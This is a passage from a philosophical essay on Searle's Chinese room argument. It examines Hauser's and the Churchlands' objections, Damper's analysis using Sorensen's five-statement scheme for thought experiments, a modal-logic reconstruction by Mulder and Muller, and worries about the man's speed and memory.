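Hauser thinks that the doubt about interpretation applies to people as much as to computers. In practice, nobody wonders whether "cherry" refers to cherries, either in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet or when the farmer says the word. But philosophers such as W. V. Quine have argued that the evidence never quite fixes what a word refers to, and Hauser thinks that this applies to the farmer's thoughts too. Searle considers such a conclusion about people absurd. If it is absurd, though, the availability of other interpretations cannot be enough to show that a system means nothing.

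Searle also says that Axiom 3 is "at one level" true by definition, and that someone could define the terms differently. He distinguishes formal elements, "which have no intrinsic meaning or content", from things that do have intrinsic content. If "formal" is defined this way, Axiom 3 is beyond dispute. But then Axiom 1 has to mean that running programs have no intrinsic meaning, and the examples of Turing machines and beer cans show only that programmers can ignore meaning when they specify a program.

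### Symbols and light

Searle replies that the luminous room is not like the Chinese room. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, and he calls their account "a causal story right down to the ground". He thinks no such account is possible for formal symbols, because the only relevant properties of 0s and 1s are abstract and already known.

Searle presents the Churchlands with a dilemma. If by syntax they mean something purely abstract, it cannot cause anything, and their comparison with electromagnetic waves fails. If they mean the physics of the machine running the program, the comparison holds but is irrelevant to strong AI, for which the physics does not matter.

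The first half of this is convincing. Numbers and rules, considered in the abstract, don't light rooms or produce thoughts. The second half overlooks the possibility that what matters is how the parts of the machine affect one another. A combination lock opens only when someone enters 4, 7, 1. Each part has its physical powers because of the material it is made of, but a brass lock and a steel one can have the same power to open only for the right numbers, so that power is neither an abstract sequence nor a special property of brass.

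Searle comes close to admitting powers of this sort. He says that the only power symbols have as symbols is to cause the next step in the program "when the machine is running". A believer in strong AI can accept this and add that very many such steps, suitably organised, amount to understanding. She may be wrong. The history of physics is no evidence that she is right, because Maxwell's successors could measure light independently, while there is no agreed way to measure understanding. But her claim is about a causal process, so it does not contradict the fact that symbols in the abstract cause nothing.

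The same point weakens Searle's answer to critics who would put the computer in a robot and connect it to cameras and motors. He says they tacitly give up strong AI by adding causal relations with the outside world to the handling of symbols. Hauser disagrees because running a program is already a causal process, and he regards causes outside the machine as a natural extension of the theory.

### Can the room support the axiom?

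If Axiom 3 is not a logical truth, Searle needs the room as evidence for it, and the Churchlands read the story that way. Searle himself says in 1990 that the room demonstrated the axiom, but Hauser finds that elsewhere he rests the story on the axiom. Hauser says that each "takes in the other's laundry", but the story cannot both support the axiom and depend on it.

Hauser also notices that if the room works as evidence, most of the derivation is unnecessary. The man in the room runs a *program*, not just any formal system. If the story shows that running a program is not sufficient for semantics, Searle needs only Axiom 2 to conclude that running one is not sufficient for a mind, and the argument is valid even on Hauser's simple reading. Searle can then drop Axioms 1 and 3, and the argument no longer depends on what "syntactic" means.

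But the story shows this only if nothing in the room has semantics. Searle describes a man who does not know what the symbols mean. In his 1980 reply to his commentators, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that an *agent* could run the program "and still not have the right kind of intentionality". This supports a weaker axiom, that handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to know what they mean. To conclude that nothing in the room has semantics, Searle must again reason from the man to the whole system.

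One way to use the room avoids this step. A reader can ignore the man's mind and look around the room. He will find baskets, a book, some paper and a person moving things about according to rules, but nothing that could be the meaning of a Chinese sentence. Leibniz argued like this in the *Monadology*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception.

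According to the encyclopedia, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see at best some squirts of neurotransmitters, and nothing to explain the experience of understanding a language either. Yet Searle is certain that brains produce understanding, so he cannot hold that a process lacks meaning whenever inspecting its parts reveals none. He can say that people know from their own case that brains have minds, and have no such knowledge about computers. That gives him a reason to be more confident about brains, but it does not show that a computer running the right program could lack semantics, which is what Axiom 3 requires.

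## Whether the fault lies in the logic or in the story

In every version of the argument, Searle's evidence that a program can run without producing understanding is a story about a man in a room. Damper, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thinks this explains much of the trouble. Philosophers have to turn the story into premises before they can check the logic, and they do it in different ways. In 2006 he tried to organize the replies to Searle using a scheme that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shaffer's paper as a response to this analysis, but Shaffer does not cite Damper.

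### Five statements that cannot all be true

In *Precis of Thought Experiments*, Sorensen treats a thought experiment as a paradox, a few statements that each look plausible but cannot all be true. The official aim is to refute one of them, the theory under attack.

Feldman, in *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, illustrates this with Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Jones does not get the job, but the person who gets it also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is justified and true, but he is right only by luck, so most philosophers deny that he knew it. Anyone who defends this view of knowledge must say either that it does not imply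 that Smith knew, that a justified belief cannot be true by luck, or that a lucky truth can be knowledge. Feldman thinks Gettier's example succeeds because these answers are so implausible.

*Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments* (Mulder and Muller, 2023) sets out the scheme in symbols. A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case".

1. S. The theory is true.
2. S → □I. If the theory is true, then I is necessarily true.
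3. (I ∧ C) □→ W. If I were true and the imagined case C were real, W would be true.
4. ¬◇W. W is impossible.
5. ◇C. The imagined case is possible.

As Mulder and Muller report, Damper takes S to be strong AI and I to be the implementation of the Chinese program. C is Searle carrying out the program by hand and behaving just like a native speaker, and W is Searle understanding Chinese. "The implementation of the program" is not yet something that could be true or false, so I has to be spelled out. One natural way of doing so gives:

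1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then necessarily, whatever runs the right program understands Chinese.
3. If that were so, and the man worked through the program by hand and answered like a native speaker, he would understand Chinese.
4. It is impossible for the man to understand Chinese.
5. It is possible for the man to work through the program by hand and answer like a native speaker.

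Statement 4 is too strong as worded, because the man could learn Chinese. It has to mean that he cannot understand Chinese merely by matching shapes according to rules. Gettier's case already includes a similar qualification, since it is absurd there to say that someone knows something *when it is only true by luck*.

If the five statements are inconsistent, a critic who says that Searle's argument fails has to choose a statement to reject. Sorensen says in *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman* that one benefit of the scheme is that it lays out the critic's options in this way.

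### Where each reply fits

Searle rejects statement 1. Supporters of the systems reply agree with him that the man does not understand Chinese, but they reject statement 3 because they think the system runs the program and the man is only part of it. Supporters of the virtual mind reply reject statement 2 because they think strong AI implies only that running the program creates understanding in someone or something. Copeland need not reject any of the five, since he objects that Searle has given no good reason to accept statement 3.

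Other critics grant that nothing in the room understands Chinese but think a different machine would. Supporters of what Searle called the robot reply would give the computer cameras and arms so that it could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does. Supporters of the brain simulator reply want a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Both groups reject statement 2 if "the right program" means any program that converses well.

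Tim Crane comes close to rejecting statement 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying in 1991 that if the man also started acting among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but the man would then be doing more than following the program. Sprevak casts doubt on statement 5 by denying that a person can run every program.

Jerry Fodor's objection, also from 1991, is harder to classify. He held that a machine runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next effect, with no man in between, so Searle in the room is not running the program. Fodor rejects statement 5 if it means that the man can run the program, but if it means only that the man can work through the steps, Fodor can accept it and reject statement 3 instead. Searle called this objection "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had met, and complained that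 Fodor gave no argument for it. Fodor and Searle disagree about what counts as running a program, and the five statements do not settle that question.

Damper thinks much of the debate about syntax and semantics comes down to disagreements of this kind, because nobody has defined computation in a way that everyone accepts. His example is a computer that controls a car engine. It senses the engine's condition, simulates the mechanical system it replaced, and adjusts the fuel mixture. The simulation does the old system's job only if it counts as including the sensors and the parts that adjust the fuel. Similarly, the robot reply is a defence of strong AI only if a computation can include such parts. Otherwise, making the reply means giving up strong AI.

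### A gap in the scheme itself

Sorensen said that his five statements were inconsistent but did not prove it. Mulder and Muller prove that the statements are consistent as he wrote them.

The gap is in statement 3. On the standard account, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1973, people judge "if A were the case, B would be the case" by considering the possible worlds with A that are most like ours. "If it had rained, the match would have been off" is about a wet day otherwise much like today. But Lewis also counts such a statement as *vacuously* true when no world with A is similar enough to ours to be worth considering, because there is then no world to test it against.

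If a man could work through the program only in worlds too unlike ours to count, statement 3 would be vacuously true, whether or not he understood anything in those worlds. The other four statements, including strong AI, could also be true.

To close the gap, Mulder and Muller add the premise that if a situation is possible, and W would be true if that situation occurred, then W is possible. They find this premise plausible and cannot imagine anyone defending its denial, but they are uneasy about treating this as proof. Someone who denied the premise could reply to Searle that his room is possible but too remote from reality for claims about what would happen in it to have any force.

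Replacing the letters with words shows that this reply is weaker than it looks. If the man himself runs the program, and whatever runs it understands Chinese, then he understands Chinese in every world where both are true, however remote. The gap remains only if the man works through the steps without being what runs the program, and in that case the systems reply already gives a reason to reject statement 3.

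Searle can also avoid the gap by claiming less. He needs only a possible case in which the man follows the rules without coming to understand Chinese, which is weaker than statement 4's claim that the man *could not* come to understand it that way. He can replace statements 4 and 5 with ◇(C ∧ ¬W), and statement 3 with □((I ∧ C) → W). If strong AI makes I true in every world, then in the world where the man works through the program without understanding Chinese, he also understands it, which is a contradiction. Deriving it doesn't require Lewis's account of "would". This argument is close to the short *reductio* in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

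Bunzl, in *Bunzl on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, complains that Sorensen uses more modal logic than thought experiments require. He thinks a good thought experiment applies a general claim to a particular case and derives a consequence that nobody can accept. He seems to be right that the Chinese room needs less modal logic. Sorensen answers that he offered his scheme as a practical way of classifying thought experiments, and that the same argument can always be put in other forms.

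### What the story leaves out

Damper's own objection to Searle, from 2004, is to the imaginary case rather than the form of the argument. He accuses Searle of what Sorensen calls the fallacy of undersupposing, which is describing an imaginary case in so little detail that readers unknowingly add their own. They then argue as if they disagreed about one case, when they are judging several.

Damper says it is reasonable to say that Searle left out "everything". Searle does not explain how the program stores its knowledge of the world, or how it works out which facts stay the same when something changes, which AI researchers call the frame problem. Nor does he explain how it would respond if someone asked what the question before last was. Damper expects Searle to reply that the people who claim machines can understand should supply these details. But Schank's program could not have passed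 the Turing test. Damper thinks that if Searle means a program that could pass it, Searle must describe one or admit that he cannot.

In 2004 nobody could have described a rule book for conversing fluently in Chinese. Today someone could fill one with the weights and arithmetic of a language model that speaks fluent Chinese, so this part of the complaint is now much weaker.

Adding details can change how people judge the case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the program controls a giant robot. If asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer that it sees its old friend Shakey, while Searle, asked the same question in English over the telephone, would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashed much of Tokyo while Searle sat following his rules, he would not be guilty of homicide. A reader who had pictured only slips of paper passing under a door may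 more readily think that somebody other than Searle is involved. But no such details would teach Searle any Chinese, so the story's lack of detail matters mainly for his claim about the whole system.

Damper is right that Searle's readers fill in the story differently, but this cannot be the whole explanation for their disagreement. If missing details were the main cause, supplying them should end the dispute. In *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, Damper suggests that it might help to replace Chinese conversation with a task that programs can already do, and mentions the "chess room" that Roland Puccetti proposed in 1980. But the instructions for Turing's paper chess machine are complete, and it is still debatable who, if anyone, is playing chess. Similarly, developers of language models can inspect every weight, and researchers are still divided over whether the models understand anything.

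Damper, who follows Abelson in treating understanding as a matter of degree, also asks why the controversy has lasted so long if the man is a clear case of not understanding. One answer is that many of Searle's critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese and have been arguing about whether something other than the man does.

### Speed and memory

Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room* raises the simpler difficulty that the room could never keep pace with a native speaker, and speed matters in a Turing test. If the rule book contained a language model, a man would take thousands of years to produce each word.

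Searle can stipulate that the people outside the room wait as long as he needs to produce each answer. A believer in strong AI could object that understanding requires a certain speed, as visible light requires a certain frequency. But a program does not determine how fast it runs, so this objection adds a condition to the theory that the right program is enough for understanding.

Douglas Hofstadter, one of the 1980 commentators, objected more subtly that the man would need speed and mental power far beyond any human's to do what Searle describes. He therefore accused Searle of inviting readers to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human". In 1991 Dennett called this the definitive refutation and said Searle had never adequately answered it. Searle responded by listing the times he had replied. Damper, who describes himself as neutral here, thinks Searle did reply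 but did not obviously address the main criticism.

John Preston, who co-edited a collection of essays on the Chinese room in 2002, thinks all such objections are misunderstandings. He says it is irrelevant in principle that the man would have to work unimaginably fast or might be unable to memorise the program. Einstein asked what we would observe if we rode on the front of a beam of light, which nobody can do either. Sorensen is also reluctant to dismiss a thought experiment for being bizarre. He thinks such a dismissal succeeds only if the case is impossible in a way that matters to the question.

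Damper finds this too cryptic. For the Chinese room, though, whether the man's speed and memory matter depends on how strong a link strong AI claims between running a program and having a mind. They matter if the link holds only under our laws of nature, as Chalmers thinks, but not if it is supposed to hold in every possible world.

Damper's main answer to Preston is that Searle claims to *know* what it would be like to be this man, and assumes his readers know too. Damper compares this with Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel thought people could form only a sketchy idea of a bat's experience by extrapolating from their own.

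Damper also thinks that Einstein was better placed than Searle. Einstein had a well-developed physical theory to guide him, and his predictions could soon be tested in practice. In 1919 Arthur Eddington observed the sun's gravity bending starlight during an eclipse, as Einstein had predicted. Even so, Einstein's common sense misled him about pairs of particles that interact and fly apart, and experiments in 1982 largely favoured his opponent Niels Bohr. Philosophers of mind have no comparable theory, and Damper thinks that Searle's story is too far from any practical test to teach them anything. By contrast, *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014) accepts thought experiments that identify flaws in established theories, but rejects the use of intuitions as evidence for a hypothesis. Searle could say that he is only identifying a flaw, but he still relies on intuition when he judges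 that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

It is unclear how much a practical test would help. Feldman doubts that carrying out a philosophical thought experiment is ever useful, since arranging for a real person to hold a belief like Smith's would teach us nothing new about whether it was knowledge. Sorensen disagrees, and gives the example of a perfectly uniform hair pulled equally from both ends. Some philosophers hold that nothing happens without a reason, which seems to imply that the hair will never break, since it has no more reason to break in one place than in another. That looks absurd, but it would no longer look absurd if a barber tried it and the hair held. A real Chinese room would be of limited use, since it would add only the man's own report, and few of Searle's critics dispute what the man would say.

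The comparison with the bat also suits the version of Searle's story in which the man memorises the room better than it suits the original. In the original, the man looks up shapes, copies other shapes and keeps notes. Anyone can do that for an afternoon, and a longer job would be more of the same. The man who memorises the room is much harder to imagine, because he has to hold the entire program in his head and nobody knows what having such a memory would be like.

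This is awkward for Searle, because his answer to the systems reply depends on the version of the story in which the man memorises everything in the room. Readers can judge the man's experience fairly confidently in the original version, where most of the system is outside him. They have much less reason to trust their judgment once he contains the whole system.

### A faulty step or a weak premise?

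Feldman doubts that supposing too much or too little is a fallacy. Sorensen defines fallacies as rules of inference, and Feldman cannot find a bad inference in the examples. In one of them, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considers a person who must either punish an innocent man or bring on a nuclear war, and asks why the person should not fake the punishment. Feldman thinks she may have made a mistake, but he does not see what bad rule she used. Sorensen concedes that the theory of fallacies is poorly developed and that it is unclear which parts belong to logic and which to psychology.

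Feldman's doubt also applies to Damper's charge against Searle. Only an inference can be invalid, and describing a case in too little detail is not an inference. A reader who fills in the missing details and keeps them fixed can check whether the premises are true of that case without changing the form of the argument. Two readers who fill in different details may reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning badly.

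A story with little detail makes equivocation easier. A reader may accept that the man could memorise and run the program because she imagines someone with superhuman powers, and accept that he would understand nothing because she imagines herself reciting a few rules. Both judgments are reasonable, but they are about different people, so she cannot combine them to reach Searle's conclusion.

If a reader imagines an ordinary human being in the room, the premise that he could do the job is false, at least under our laws of nature. If she imagines a superhuman, she loses her main reason for believing that he would understand nothing, which was that she would understand nothing in his place. Searle could stipulate that the man is just like us except for his speed and memory, and many readers would allow it, but they would still need a reason to think that such large changes would make no difference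 to what he understood.
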